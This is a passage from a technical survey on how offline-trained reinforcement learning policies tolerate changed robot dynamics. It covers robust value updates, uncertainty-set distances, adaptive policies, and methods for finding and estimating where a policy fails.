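An easy change hurt the policy trained on a tenth of the data more than a medium change hurt the policy trained on all of it. Qiao and colleagues think the policy overfits the small sample of the standard hopper's movements. Poorer coverage of unusual postures could also explain the result.

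Their method, DROCO, updates its value estimates differently for the two kinds of record. For the standard hopper's records, it uses the ordinary update but takes the maximum only over recorded actions. For the restricted hopper's records, it uses the robust Bellman operator with a Wasserstein set around that hopper's physics. If the set is large enough, it should contain both the standard hopper and altered versions of it.

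Nobody can list the environments in that set, so Qiao and colleagues rewrite the minimum over environments as a minimum over states near the recorded next state $s'$. This is called the dual form:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\bar s:\;d(s',\bar s)\le\rho}\;\max_{a'}Q(\bar s,a')\Big]$$

An algorithm can now slightly disturb recorded states and use the lowest value it finds. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020) had already linked robustness to changed dynamics with robustness to changed states in this way.

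The dual form is exact if no outcome may move further than $\rho$. It is not exact for the Wasserstein distance as the paper defines it, because that distance limits only the average movement. With $\rho=0.1$, a change in the environment could move 1% of the probability by 10 units, perhaps into a fall, and leave the rest alone. The dual form misses this change because it covers only states within 0.1 of the original outcome.

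Two propositions describe what the update achieves, and both require $\rho$ to be large enough. For every record from the restricted hopper, the states within $\rho$ of the recorded next state must include every state the standard hopper could have reached by taking the same action from the same state.

- **Robustness to mismatched training data.** Suppose also that the learned values change by at most $K$ per unit of distance between states. Then, for every state and action in the restricted hopper's data, the learned value is never above the best value achievable on the standard hopper with recorded actions, and at most $2\gamma\rho K/(1-\gamma)$ below it.
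- **Robustness to a change after training.** Suppose the change moves the standard hopper's next-state distribution by at most $c$ in Wasserstein distance, for every state and action. Here $c$ is the largest distance for which all states within $c$ of the standard hopper's next state are also within $\rho$ of the restricted hopper's. Then, from any starting state in the restricted hopper's data, the policy earns at least its learned value on the changed hopper.

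For example, if the two hoppers' next states are at most 0.03 apart and $\rho$ is 0.05, the margin $c$ left for later changes is 0.02. The less the second robot resembles the first, the larger $\rho$ has to be, and the more the method may underestimate returns. With $\gamma=0.99$, $K=10$ and $\rho=0.01$, the learned value can be 19.8 too low. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the highest possible return is 100. The learned value is also the guaranteed return, so a very cautious policy has only a weak guarantee. The second proposition also has the problem with averages, since a change could stay within $c$ on average but occasionally throw the robot far off. This can't happen with deterministic physics, because each action has a single next state.

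The algorithm they tested does not use a fixed $\rho$, and the second proposition does not cover it. It trains several networks on the standard hopper's data to predict that hopper's next state, and takes the lowest value among their predictions. This avoids an overly large set when the two robots differ a lot. But the predictions of networks trained on one hopper differ mainly because the data are limited, so the differences measure sampling error, like the radius that Wang, Xiong and Zou use. With enough data the predictions would converge, and the margin for later changes would mostly disappear.

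DROCO nevertheless did well in simulation. Across 16 pairs of datasets, it averaged a score of 69 on the unchanged robot, compared with 61 for OTDF, the best of the six other methods. Qiao and colleagues also changed the robot after training. These are the results for HalfCheetah with expert data, where the second dataset came from a HalfCheetah with restricted joints.

| Method | Normal score | Loss, easy joint change | Loss, easy change of body shape | Loss, worst nearby states |
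|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 67.4 | 19.3% | 42.1% | 37.9% |
| OTDF | 79.6 | over 50% | 62.4% | 73.6% |
| IGDF | 47.6 | over 50% | 78.9% | 84.0% |

In the last column, an adversary replaced each next state with the nearby state with the lowest estimated value. OTDF scored 12 points higher than DROCO on the normal robot, but DROCO scored higher after each of these changes.

The joint change is the least convincing test because the training data already included a robot with restricted joints. The data included no robot with a different body shape, and DROCO lost more than twice as much when the body shape changed. Qiao and colleagues also attribute this difference to the training data. Much of the protection against joint changes may therefore come from training on data from a similar robot rather than from the worst-case calculation.

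### When a slightly heavier body is outside the set

A radius in total variation or KL divergence doesn't correspond to a particular change in mass. Suppose a torque raises a joint's speed from 2.00 to 2.40 on the normal runner and to 2.35 on a slightly heavier one. In a deterministic simulator, each outcome has probability 1 on its own runner and 0 on the other, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and the KL divergence is infinite. Both values would be the same whether the second runner were a gram heavier or ten times as heavy.

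A total variation set with a radius below 1 excludes all of these runners, and a set with a radius of 1 contains every possible environment. A set with a radius of 0.1 does contain a runner that moves normally 90% of the time and jumps to the worst possible state the other 10%. A KL set of any radius contains only the original runner. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that total variation and Wasserstein sets, unlike KL sets, can give probability to next states that were impossible before.

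Randomness in the physics makes these distances finite, but they then depend on the amount of randomness. If the joint's speed has normally distributed noise, the same change from 2.40 to 2.35 has these sizes:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Total variation | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 12.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

The Wasserstein distance stays at 0.05 because it measures how far the outcome moves. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives this as a reason for using it, since a model of a machine may well have a systematic error, but probably not a large one. KL divergence ignores how far apart outcomes are. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023), a study of one-step decisions, points out that two changes can therefore have the same KL divergence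 even when one is much more serious.

A Wasserstein set can include a heavier runner, but only if it also allows some disturbances much larger than the extra mass would cause. Ignoring gravity, doubling the mass halves the speed that a given torque adds. A hard push that added 0.4 now adds 0.2, which changes the next state by 0.2, while a gentle push that added 0.04 now adds 0.02, a change of only 0.02. A single radius for all pushes must be at least 0.2 to include the heavier runner, so it allows disturbances to the gentle pushes ten times as large as the extra mass would cause, and in any direction. The result also depends on units, because a state combines angles with speeds and someone has to decide how many radians count as much as one radian per second.

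These sets also cover only changes in the dynamics. The theorems assume that the policy sees the true state, so they don't cover a drifting sensor, however large the radius. Uncertain rewards need a separate set, though Grand-Clément calls that case somewhat easier.

### Choosing the radius

Recordings from one environment can determine the radius for sampling error, as in Wang, Xiong and Zou's formula, but they contain no information about how much that environment will change later. According to the 2023 study of one-step decisions, even a first estimate of a KL radius is not straightforward.

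Recordings from several machines of different ages could help set the radius by showing how far their next states differ. An engineer with a physical model who expects loads of up to 5 kg could instead simulate them, measure how far the next states move and set a Wasserstein radius for each state and action. But the engineer could also use the model to train or test the policy on those loads directly, without including all the other disturbances that the uncertainty set allows. The guarantee is most useful when the possible changes are small, varied and hard to list.

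The radius can also be tuned. DROCO has a coefficient that multiplies its penalty for the worst predicted state, and 1 gives the full worst case. The best value was 0.1 on one hopper dataset and 1.0 on one walker dataset. Qiao and colleagues found that values of at most 1 suit most tasks, because the full worst case more often underestimates than overestimates. They compared the settings by running the policies, which a user with only recordings can't do.

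The radius must be large enough to include the change that eventually happens, but making it larger than that sacrifices return unnecessarily. In the example with two actions, a cautious policy that picks B earns 8 instead of 9 whenever the environment stays the same. Larger radii can make the policy useless. Wang, Bastian and colleagues show that once a KL radius reaches $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability, the worst-case environment can make any possible next state certain. For action A, whose bad outcome has a probability of 0.1, this happens at a radius of 2.3. At a radius of 6.9, a robot with a one in a thousand chance of falling at each step would have to plan as if every step ended in a fall, and its best policy might then be to stand still.

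## Policies that adjust after deployment

An adaptive policy changes its behaviour during deployment in response to what it observes, so it might be able to identify which environment it is in and act accordingly. If a runner can detect that it has become heavier and change its gait, engineers may not need to know beforehand which weights it tolerates.

### Several environments fit the same records

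Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, argue that offline policies should adapt even if the environment never changes. A fixed dataset $D$ usually leaves several environments $M$ possible, because they agree on the recorded actions and differ on others. The policy should then maximise its average return over them, weighted by how plausible each one is given the data:

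$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M|D)}\big[J(\pi;M)\big]$$

During deployment, the history $h$ of states, actions and rewards makes some of these environments more plausible and others less:

$$P(M|D,h)\propto P(M|D)\,P(h|M)$$

The best action depends on these updated probabilities, so the best policy generally needs memory. A policy that takes only the current state as input cannot use what happened earlier in the run.

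In their main example, an agent has 50 steps to leave a room with four doors, one of them unlocked. Each run comes with a photograph of an aeroplane, car, ship or truck, and the kind of vehicle indicates which door is unlocked. The agent has learned from a limited set of photographs, so it can misclassify a new one. To use invented numbers, suppose that for some photograph it gives the doors probabilities of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and that trying a door takes 15 steps. A fixed policy that goes to the likeliest door gets out 60% of the time and otherwise pushes against a locked door until time runs out. An adaptive policy that finds the first door locked raises the probabilities of the other three to 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% and tries the likeliest of them. It has time for three doors, so it gets out 95% of the time.

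Ghosh and colleagues trained such a policy with five value networks. During a run, their method gives more weight to the networks whose predictions match what happens. The policy often escaped even when only one of the five had classified the photograph correctly. A pessimistic policy, which penalised actions whose estimated values differed across the networks, did worse than a single network. It tended to get stuck before it reached any door, because when one network rated going right highest and another rated going up highest, staying put had the highest value after the penalty.

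They also prove that an agent without memory can do arbitrarily worse than one with memory. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, $n$ steps from either end, and must leave in as few steps as possible. The exit is equally likely to be at either end. With memory, the agent can walk to one end and, if there is no exit, to the other. This takes $n$ or $3n$ steps, which averages 200 for $n=100$. Without memory, it cannot tell from its position whether it has already tried one end, and it needs at least $n^2/2$ steps on average, or 5,000 for $n=100$.

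The gains on standard tasks were smaller. After training on 1,000 Procgen mazes, the adaptive policy solved 79% of new mazes and the pessimistic one 75%. With 200 training mazes, they solved 31% and 23%. On D4RL the improvement was minor, probably because those datasets seldom leave several clearly different possibilities open.

A change in the environment is a harder case for this argument, because the records can contradict the new environment. At the same torque, the heavier runner's joint reaches a speed of 2.35 and the normal runner's reaches 2.40, with noise of 0.01. A typical record of that torque multiplies the odds that the runner is the normal one rather than the heavier one by about 270,000. Canceling out 1,000 such records would take roughly 1,000 deployment steps with the same torque. The remedy is to assume from the start that the mass may differ between recording and deployment,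 but someone must then specify which changes are possible.

### Preparing a policy to improve

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) list changed conditions and gaps in the data as separate reasons for a policy to adapt. They argue that when a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline training should prepare it to improve instead of producing a finished policy. Such a policy needs memory, so that experience can affect its later decisions. It also needs exploration, meaning it keeps some probability on promising actions that the data covers poorly, and self-correction, because some of those actions will turn out badly.

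They distinguish four forms of adaptation, which designers can combine:

| Form | Network parameters | New data | Example for a runner that has become heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Unchanged | Little | A policy with memory pushes harder after several slow steps |
| Test-time planning | Unchanged | Little | A planner compares predicted action sequences before each step |
| Test-time training | Temporary update | Little | A few updates adjust the network to the heavier body |
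| Online fine-tuning | Lasting update | Much | Reinforcement learning continues on the heavier runner |

Let $J_k(\pi;c)$ be the expected return of a policy's $k$-th run in context $c$, with memory carried over from one run to the next. Ni and colleagues propose to judge policies by their total over $K$ successive runs, averaged over a distribution $p$ of test contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\big[J_1(\pi;c)+J_2(\pi;c)+\dots+J_K(\pi;c)\big]$$

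Which policy scores higher can depend on $K$, the number of runs in the total. Suppose a fixed policy gets a return of 60 in every run, while an adaptive one gets 20, then 50, then 80 from the third run on. The fixed policy is ahead after four runs, 240 to 230, but behind after five, 300 to 310. The total also doesn't show the adaptive policy's low return in the first run, so Ni and colleagues recommend reporting the return of each run as well.

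They respond to the objection that offline training should only supply a stable starting point and leave adaptation to later online learning. They accept this where online experience is plentiful, but argue that a policy confined to a narrow range of actions gives later learning little to build on. Another objection is that many offline methods already adapt, since Decision Transformer, for example, has memory. They reply that such methods usually still choose among recorded behaviours and do not preserve the ability to explore.

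### When a trial costs too much

The most serious opposing view is that caution should come first. An early method called MAPLE comes with a theorem that helps to weigh it. Chen, Yu and colleagues, in *Offline Model-based Adaptable Policy Learning* (2021), compare an adaptive policy, which needs up to $N$ steps to identify its environment, with a cautious one that avoids everything the data leave uncertain. The adaptive policy's advantage is at least

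$$\Delta_c-\Delta_p-\gamma^{N+1}\Delta_s.$$

Here $\Delta_c$ is how much worse the cautious policy performs than the best possible policy, $\Delta_p$ is what the adaptive policy loses while it tries things out, and $\Delta_s$ is what it loses because those trials leave it in a worse state.

In one example, an agent can go back and forth between two states and earn 1 every two steps. It can also try an unknown action that gives a reward of either 100 or −20 and then returns it to the start. Over 100 steps, an agent that only goes back and forth earns 50. An agent that tries the action once, and repeats it only if the reward is 100, earns 2,525 in the good case and 29 in the bad one. Trying the action is worthwhile if the probability of the good case is above about 1%. If the bad outcome instead wrecked the machine, with a reward of −10,000, that probability would need to be about 80%.

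Ni and colleagues reply that their position concerns only policies that will keep learning, and that adaptation is compatible with moderate caution, which a user can adjust during deployment. They also point out that planning over long horizons can limit the value overestimation that made pessimism necessary. This argument doesn't address the safety concern, because a harmful trial is unacceptable even if the average value is accurate. Their reply is convincing for a robot that might drop a box, but a system that sets drug doses may cause the harm its designers had to prevent with its first wrong dose, before it can correct itself.

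### Recognising the environment from recent steps

MAPLE learns an ensemble of models from the recordings and trains one policy in all of them. The models' predictions are similar where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere. The policy uses a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of past steps, to infer which model it is in. With 14 models, MAPLE beat all its competitors on 7 of 12 D4RL tasks.

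MAPLE's performance depended on the number of models used in training. With 200 models and longer imagined runs, its score on Hopper's medium-expert data rose from 42.5 to 95.3, although training took ten times as long. With 50 models on one Walker2d dataset, extending the imagined runs from 10 steps to 40 made MAPLE worse than plain MOPO, apparently because the policy had learned to recognise those 50 models and misjudged the real environment. Chen and colleagues tested only the unchanged environment, so their results show that the policy can adapt to gaps in the data, but not whether it can adapt to a heavier body.

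A later study, *TEA* (Ormancı, Swazinna and colleagues, 2025), tested policies under changed physics. It trained BCQ on recordings from five versions of a cart that balances a pole, with different cart masses and pole lengths. A second network compressed sequences of 16 states and the actions between them into four numbers, which the policy received as extra input. In ten new versions with masses and lengths drawn from the same ranges, the extra input raised the average return from 48.7 to 63.7.

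The gain was uneven, with the return doubling from about 36 to 72 in two versions and rising by less than 1 point in two others. The task gives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500, so returns this low mean that both policies usually dropped the pole early. At a threshold of 50 steps, the extra input raised the number of tolerated versions from two to seven. At a threshold of 100, both policies tolerated only one. The method also needs five sequences of 16 steps, or 80 steps in total, before it can compute its first summary, while the ordinary policy's average run lasts 49 steps.

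In *Residual Learning and Context Encoding for Adaptive Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024) kept an offline policy fixed and trained a second policy online that used a summary of the last ten steps to correct it. Over 250,000 online steps, the simulated robot's masses and joint damping changed at the start of every run, to between 0.75 and 1.25 times normal.

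| Starting data or task | Fine-tuning without memory | Corrections with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 102.6 | 94.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 73.0 | 90.8 |
| Balancing pendulum, 0.25 to 5 times normal mass | 72.7 | 100 |

Memory was unnecessary on Hopper. Nakhaei and colleagues suspect that the policy without memory learned to push harder regardless of the mass. Memory helped a lot on the pendulum, where too much force is as bad as too little.

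They then changed Hopper's joint friction and foot length, neither of which had varied during training. The policy with memory did better than the one without on almost all of these changes, and its results varied less. This is some of the best evidence that an adaptive policy can cope with a kind of change it hasn't trained on, though it comes from one robot, one dataset and one competing method. The policy without memory did better on changes within the training range, especially small ones.

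The final command is 75% of the offline policy's command plus 25% of the correction, which limits how much the policy can compensate. If commands lie between −1 and 1 and the offline policy commands 0.5, the result can be at most 0.625. A motor at half strength would need a command of 1 to deliver the original torque, so the corrected policy would have to find a different way of moving.

### Learning that continues after deployment

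Other methods keep changing the network itself. In *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the agent uses a learned model to predict how its actions will change what the camera shows, scores the predicted results and picks the best plan. After deployment, it keeps correcting the model by comparing predictions with what happens, which requires no reward signal. The parts that process images and score the results stay fixed.

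Zhang and colleagues tested two changes in each of four simulated tasks. One change rotated every movement command by 90 degrees. Another delayed commands by one step and sent them to the wrong axes. Each deployment lasted 500 runs, and they tested the policy in separate episodes every 50 runs. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Task and change | Normal physics | Changed, no adaptation | Changed, average over deployment | Changed, best test |
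|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, commands rotated | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Pushing a block, block moves sideways | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two rooms, commands rotated in waves | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Two rooms, commands rotated in a grid pattern | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Two-joint arm, first distortion | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Two-joint arm, second distortion | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
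| Reaching for a cube, commands interfere | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Reaching for a cube, commands late and swapped | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

Adaptation helped with all eight changes and raised the average from 0.27 to a best score of 0.68. On six of them, the best score came within 0.08 of a model trained from scratch on 3,000 runs with the changed physics. The arm recovered only partly, although the model trained from scratch scored almost 1.00 there. On the block task, the adapted agent did better with changed physics than the original had done with normal physics, so some of the gain comes from learning the task better. Continued training with normal physics also raised that score, from 0.27 to 0.36.

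The agent improved only when it kept its corrections from one run to the next. In a separate comparison with the same number of updates, the average best score was 0.73 when the agent kept its corrections and 0.29 when it started over in each run. An agent that can adapt to a change over 500 runs may therefore fail if it has only one.

HiP3, the method in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sets its level of caution online rather than during offline training. Offline, it trains a pool of policies that range from optimistic ones, which seek high predicted reward, to pessimistic ones, which stay where the learned model's predictions are certain. At each online step, it picks a policy based on the current state and the rewards so far, and trains that policy further.

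Several policies are kept because the best one depended on whether the environment had changed. After fine-tuning, the most optimistic policy did best when the physics and rewards had changed, while the most pessimistic did best in the unchanged task. Four other comparisons showed the same reversal.

The main test raised gravity from 9.8 to 11.5, increased friction by a fifth, added noise and altered the reward. After 100,000 online steps, HiP3 averaged 77.3 on the D4RL scale over 12 datasets. Three other methods that began with offline training averaged 40 to 45, while a method that started from scratch on the changed task averaged 59.4. This supports Ni and colleagues' warning that offline training can leave a policy too narrow to improve. With even higher gravity and further changes, HiP3 averaged 66.1 on six datasets, and the best of five competitors averaged 52.9. HiP3's performance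 still drops at the start of fine-tuning, and the final scores do not include that period. Before fine-tuning, it also runs every policy in the pool once in the changed environment to select candidates.

### The tolerance region of an adaptive policy

Wibowo and colleagues' shift adaptation score separates the immediate drop after a change from the later recovery. For JEPA-TTT, the score drops by 0.59 with grid-pattern rotation in the two rooms, then recovers fully. With the arm's second distortion, it drops by 0.63 but recovers only 0.32. A test straight after the change would show similar losses in both cases, and a test after 500 runs would not show either initial drop.

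An adaptive policy still has a tolerance region, but its owner has to decide how bad performance may get, and for how long. With $J_k(\pi;c)$ again the expected return in the $k$-th run, now counted from the change, let $n$ be the number of runs allowed for recovery and $f$ the lowest acceptable return during that time. The region is then

$$T_{\tau,f,n}(\pi)=\{c : J_k(\pi;c)\ge f \text{ for } k\le n,\;\; J_k(\pi;c)\ge\tau \text{ for } k>n\}.$$

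A fixed policy has the same expected return in every run, so for any $f\le\tau$ this is just the ordinary region $T_\tau(\pi)$.

In the JEPA-TTT experiments, adaptation widens the range of changes the agent tolerates, but how much varies widely with the criterion. Without adaptation, the agent reaches a score of 0.6 under none of the eight changes. With adaptation, it reaches 0.6 in at least one test under seven of them. Only three of these still count if the average over the whole deployment must reach 0.6, and five count if the agent may take 500 runs to recover but may not start below 0.2.

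Adaptation widens the range of changes that a breakable machine tolerates only if the original policy keeps the machine intact until adaptation starts. Nakhaei and colleagues' robot relies on its offline policy alone for the first ten steps, and the on-the-fly estimate in Augmented World Models starts only after 300 steps. Simulated robots start again after every fall, so these experiments do not account for breakage. An engineer therefore still needs to know which changes the machine can survive under the unadapted policy until adaptation starts, even if it performs badly. Adaptation also cannot help when no policy could succeed, which Nakhaei and colleagues suspect was the case for their heaviest robots because the motors were too weak.

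A policy that adapts to new contexts can also get worse in ones it used to handle. When JEPA-TTT kept training on the arm with normal physics, the score fell from nearly 1.00 to 0.95 at best. Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens when the physics change and then return to normal, and they warn that the agent may forget what it knew. For example, a robot that adapts to a heavy load might then walk badly without it. A policy that adapts only through memory can avoid this forgetting, because its parameters stay the same and resetting its memory restores its original behaviour.

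The range of changes a policy tolerates is also much harder to measure when the policy adjusts after deployment. Testing a fixed policy in one context takes a few runs, but a single JEPA-TTT deployment takes 500. At that rate, testing each of the 49 combinations of mass and damping in Ball and colleagues' grid once would take 24,500 runs. Each test also needs repeating, because what an agent learns depends on what it happens to try. When Zhang and colleagues let an ordinary reinforcement learning policy practise in the two rooms with rewards, it found the doorway within 50 runs in one deployment and after about 350 in another, and in a third it never left the first room. The order of changes may matter too, and eight changes can occur in 40,320 orders. To compare contexts, a tester also has to restore the original network before each one, because otherwise the policy keeps what it learned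 in the previous one.

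## Finding where a policy fails without testing everything

An engineer who can run only a few hundred trials has to choose them, and the best choice depends on the question:

- Can the policy fail, and how? A search steers trials towards conditions that hurt the policy, as Dawson, Parashar and Fan do in *RADIUM* (2024).
- How likely is failure? Random trials can answer this if they match the conditions of deployment. With an exact model of the environment, a computation can also put an upper limit on the probability, as Bacci and Parker show in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).
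- Where is the failure boundary, the edge of the tolerance region? Trials should then concentrate where the outcome is hard to predict. Kim does this in simulation, and Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, do it with a real robot arm.

Trials chosen to find where a policy fails can give a misleading estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use. If 60 of 100 trials in a search end in failure, the policy may still fail in only 1% of ordinary runs, because the search targets conditions where failure is likely. A thousand ordinary runs may also reveal little about where the policy starts to fail if most of them take place under conditions far from that point.

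### Searching for failures

Ayabe and colleagues' search for motor faults aimed at the single most damaging combination. Dawson and colleagues object that such searches often find only one kind of failure, so a policy retrained on the results stays vulnerable to others. RADIUM draws a varied sample of failures instead. Let $\phi$ stand for the parameters of the environment, such as the wind and the positions of obstacles, $p_0(\phi)$ for their probability, $L(\phi)$ for the cost of a run and $L^*$ for the cost that counts as failure. RADIUM samples environments in proportion to

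$$p_0(\phi)\,e^{-[L^*-L(\phi)]_+}.$$

The bracket $[x]_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and lies between −1 and 0 when $x$ is negative. If the cost in an environment is 3 below the failure threshold, the formula multiplies that environment's weight by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. If the environment causes a failure, the factor is between 1 and 2.7. The sample therefore favours failures, especially those likely to occur.

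To produce the sample, RADIUM draws environments from $p_0$, then moves them step by step. The simulator computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter affects the cost. Each move follows the gradient towards environments with higher cost and higher probability, and adds random noise so that the environments do not all reach the same failure. An acceptance test then rejects some moves to keep the sample consistent with the formula. RADIUM gradually increases the influence of the cost from zero, which gives the environments time to spread out. It alternates this search with repairs to the policy, because a repair can make old failures irrelevant and create new ones.

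Gradients are most useful when there are many parameters. In one test problem, drones had to stay within radio range of each other in a wind described by 1,280 numbers. RADIUM also has a version without gradients for ordinary simulators, but on the problems without cameras, its repaired policies failed more often than those from the gradient-based version.

Dawson and colleagues tested their results on a one-tenth-scale car that had to overtake two other cars using a depth camera. The crashes that RADIUM found in simulation also happened on the real track, but the simulation greatly underestimated how often they occur. The original policy failed in 4.4% of 1,000 random simulated runs and in 5 of 20 real ones, a gap too large for chance to explain. After the repair, it failed in 0.6% of simulated runs and 1 of 20 real ones.

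The gradient version needs a simulator in which every step is differentiable, including rendering camera images. Dawson and colleagues had to write their own. Neither version can find failures that the simulator doesn't model, such as a loose cable or a lost data packet.

### Estimating how often a policy fails

The number of runs needed to estimate a policy's failure rate doesn't depend on how many environmental factors vary. A policy that fails in at least 1% of runs has less than a 5% chance of completing 300 random runs without a failure, since $0.99^{300}\approx 0.049$. So 300 runs without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The runs must be independent, and conditions must occur in the same proportions as in deployment. Equally good evidence of a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

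Bacci and Parker compute an upper limit on the failure probability without running trials. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, works with whole regions of starting states:

1. Divide the starting states into boxes, such as all pole angles between 2 and 4 degrees combined with a range of speeds.
2. Split each box until the policy network provably chooses the same action everywhere in each piece.
3. For each piece, use the equations of motion to compute a box that contains every state the system could reach next. Do this separately for each way the hardware might carry out the action.
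4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, counting any box that touches a failure state as a failure. Then compute the highest failure probability for each starting box.
5. Split the starting boxes whose limits are too high, and recompute them.

In the experiments, the hardware executed each command twice with probability 0.2. For a large part of the pendulum's starting states, MOSAIC proved that the failure probability within seven steps was zero. Elsewhere, its upper bounds on that probability can be much too high, because the boxes it uses to group states also contain states that no run would reach.

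The pendulum computation took about 50 minutes and used about 225,000 boxes to cover only seven steps, while training episodes lasted up to 1,000. MOSAIC also needs the exact equations of motion and the probability of each fault, which an offline learner usually doesn't have. Its result describes starting states under fixed physics, so it is closer to a region of attraction than to a tolerance region. In principle, mass could be added as another dimension of each box, so that one limit would cover a range of masses, but each added dimension multiplies the number of boxes.

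### Mapping the boundary in simulation

Kim mapped the boundary of a scripted controller that picks up an object and puts it down. The method, ROBOGATE, has four steps:

1. Spread 20,000 trials over the possible settings. Half used a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper and varied all eight factors. The other half used a UR5e arm with a suction gripper and varied only five. Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of each continuous factor into as many slices as there are trials and uses each slice once, in shuffled combinations.
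2. Divide each continuous factor's range into ten bins and compute the success rate in each. Keep the part of the range that spans the bins with success rates of 30% to 70%.
3. Run 10,000 more Franka trials within these narrower ranges. Of these, 30% went to slippery objects of at least 0.5 kg, where the success rate dropped most steeply.
4. Fit a formula for the probability of success $P$ to all 20,000 Franka trials, using only the friction $\mu$ and the object's mass $m$ in kilograms:

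$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=-1.469+3.691\mu-0.419m-1.400\mu m$$

At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, and solving for $\mu$ gives the failure boundary:

$$\mu^*(m)=\frac{1.469+0.419m}{3.691-1.400m}$$

A heavier object needs more friction. Kim puts the boundary at 50% success, but ROBOGATE's deployment test requires 92%, so the table gives the friction needed for each. The trials used friction values from 0.05 to 1.2.

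| Object's mass | Friction for 50% success | Friction for 92% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 kg | 0.56 | 1.38 (above the tested range) |
| 1.0 kg | 0.82 | 1.89 (above the tested range) |
| 1.5 kg | 1.32 (above the tested range) | 2.85 (above the tested range) |

With objects heavier than about 1.4 kg, the arm has less than a 50% chance of success at every friction tested. It can reach a 92% chance only with objects lighter than about 0.25 kg. The high-success column is less reliable because few trials came from settings where the arm nearly always succeeds.

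Checking the paper against the formula also reveals two errors. The text gives the required friction for a 1 kg object as 0.62, but the formula gives 0.82. The paper also recommends friction above 0.49 and objects lighter than 0.94 kg. A 0.9 kg object with friction of 0.5 meets both limits, but the formula gives it only a 35% chance of success. Kim also recommends keeping joint errors small, which should raise that chance somewhat. Separate limits on friction and mass can't describe the boundary between success and failure, because the friction an object needs depends on its mass.

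In the trials, the arm's most common failure at most friction levels below about 0.77 was running out of time, as the gripper slipped and tried again. Above that level, the most common failure was a collision. A better grip would help with slipping but not with collisions.

The map is coarse because, with eight factors, 10,000 trials are only about as dense as a grid with three values per factor. Choosing the second stage's ranges one factor at a time can also exclude part of the boundary. The Franka arm succeeded with only 21% of objects between 0.94 and 1.23 kg, averaged over all other factors, so the 30% rule would leave such objects out of the second stage. Yet the formula puts the boundary for a 1 kg object at a friction of 0.82, well inside the tested range. That part of the boundary is probably based on the sparser first-stage data.

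It is also unclear whether concentrating the trials helped. Only 31% of the second-stage trials landed where the success rate was between 30% and 70%, while Kim expected about 40% from spreading them evenly over the narrowed ranges. Kim's wider risk formula gave a failed trial a higher risk than a successful one 78% of the time when fitted to both stages and 75.4% of the time when fitted to the first stage alone, but the first stage had half as many Franka trials as the two combined. A fair comparison would use 20,000 evenly spread trials, but Kim repeats the 75.4% for that case. The figure for sampling only near the boundary is an estimate.

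The map's main weakness for offline-trained policies is that it describes a scripted controller. Kim, who works for the company AgentAI, presents ROBOGATE as a test that learned policies should pass before deployment. But every learned model scored zero, so the results don't show which change in conditions would let a model succeed and can't locate the boundary between success and failure.

### Choosing tests on a real robot

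Liao and colleagues trained π0, a vision-language-action model, on 120 to 160 demonstrations for each of three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They then mapped how the policy performed as they varied the object's position on a grid, the height of the table and the position of a camera. They ran every combination the arm could reach to have a complete map for comparison, which took 2,331 trials of about a minute each, or 39 hours. They gave partial credit, so touching the block scored more than missing it.

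They then asked how well 100 trials could have reproduced this map. Their procedure starts with 30 random trials and fits a statistical model to the scores. The model predicts the score at every untested setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The procedure then tests the setting expected to be most informative and updates the model with the result before choosing the next one.

One of the models they tried, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar settings give similar scores. It measures the similarity of two settings $x$ and $x'$ by

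$$k(x,x')=\sigma^2 e^{-r^2},\qquad r^2=\sum_i\frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores before any trial. After one trial without random error, the variance at distance $r$ is $\sigma^2(1-e^{-2r^2})$. At $r=0.5$ this is 39% of the original variance, and at $r=2$ it is almost all of it, so the next trial should be far from the first.

The model also estimates each length $\ell_i$ from the results. If table height hardly affects the score, its estimated length will be large, and a trial at one height will count as evidence about the others. The tester therefore does not have to know beforehand which factors matter.

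The best combination used four neural networks and chose settings where their predictions differed although each prediction was fairly confident. Such differences suggest missing data. If all four networks predicted that success and failure were equally likely, the result of another trial would mostly be due to chance.

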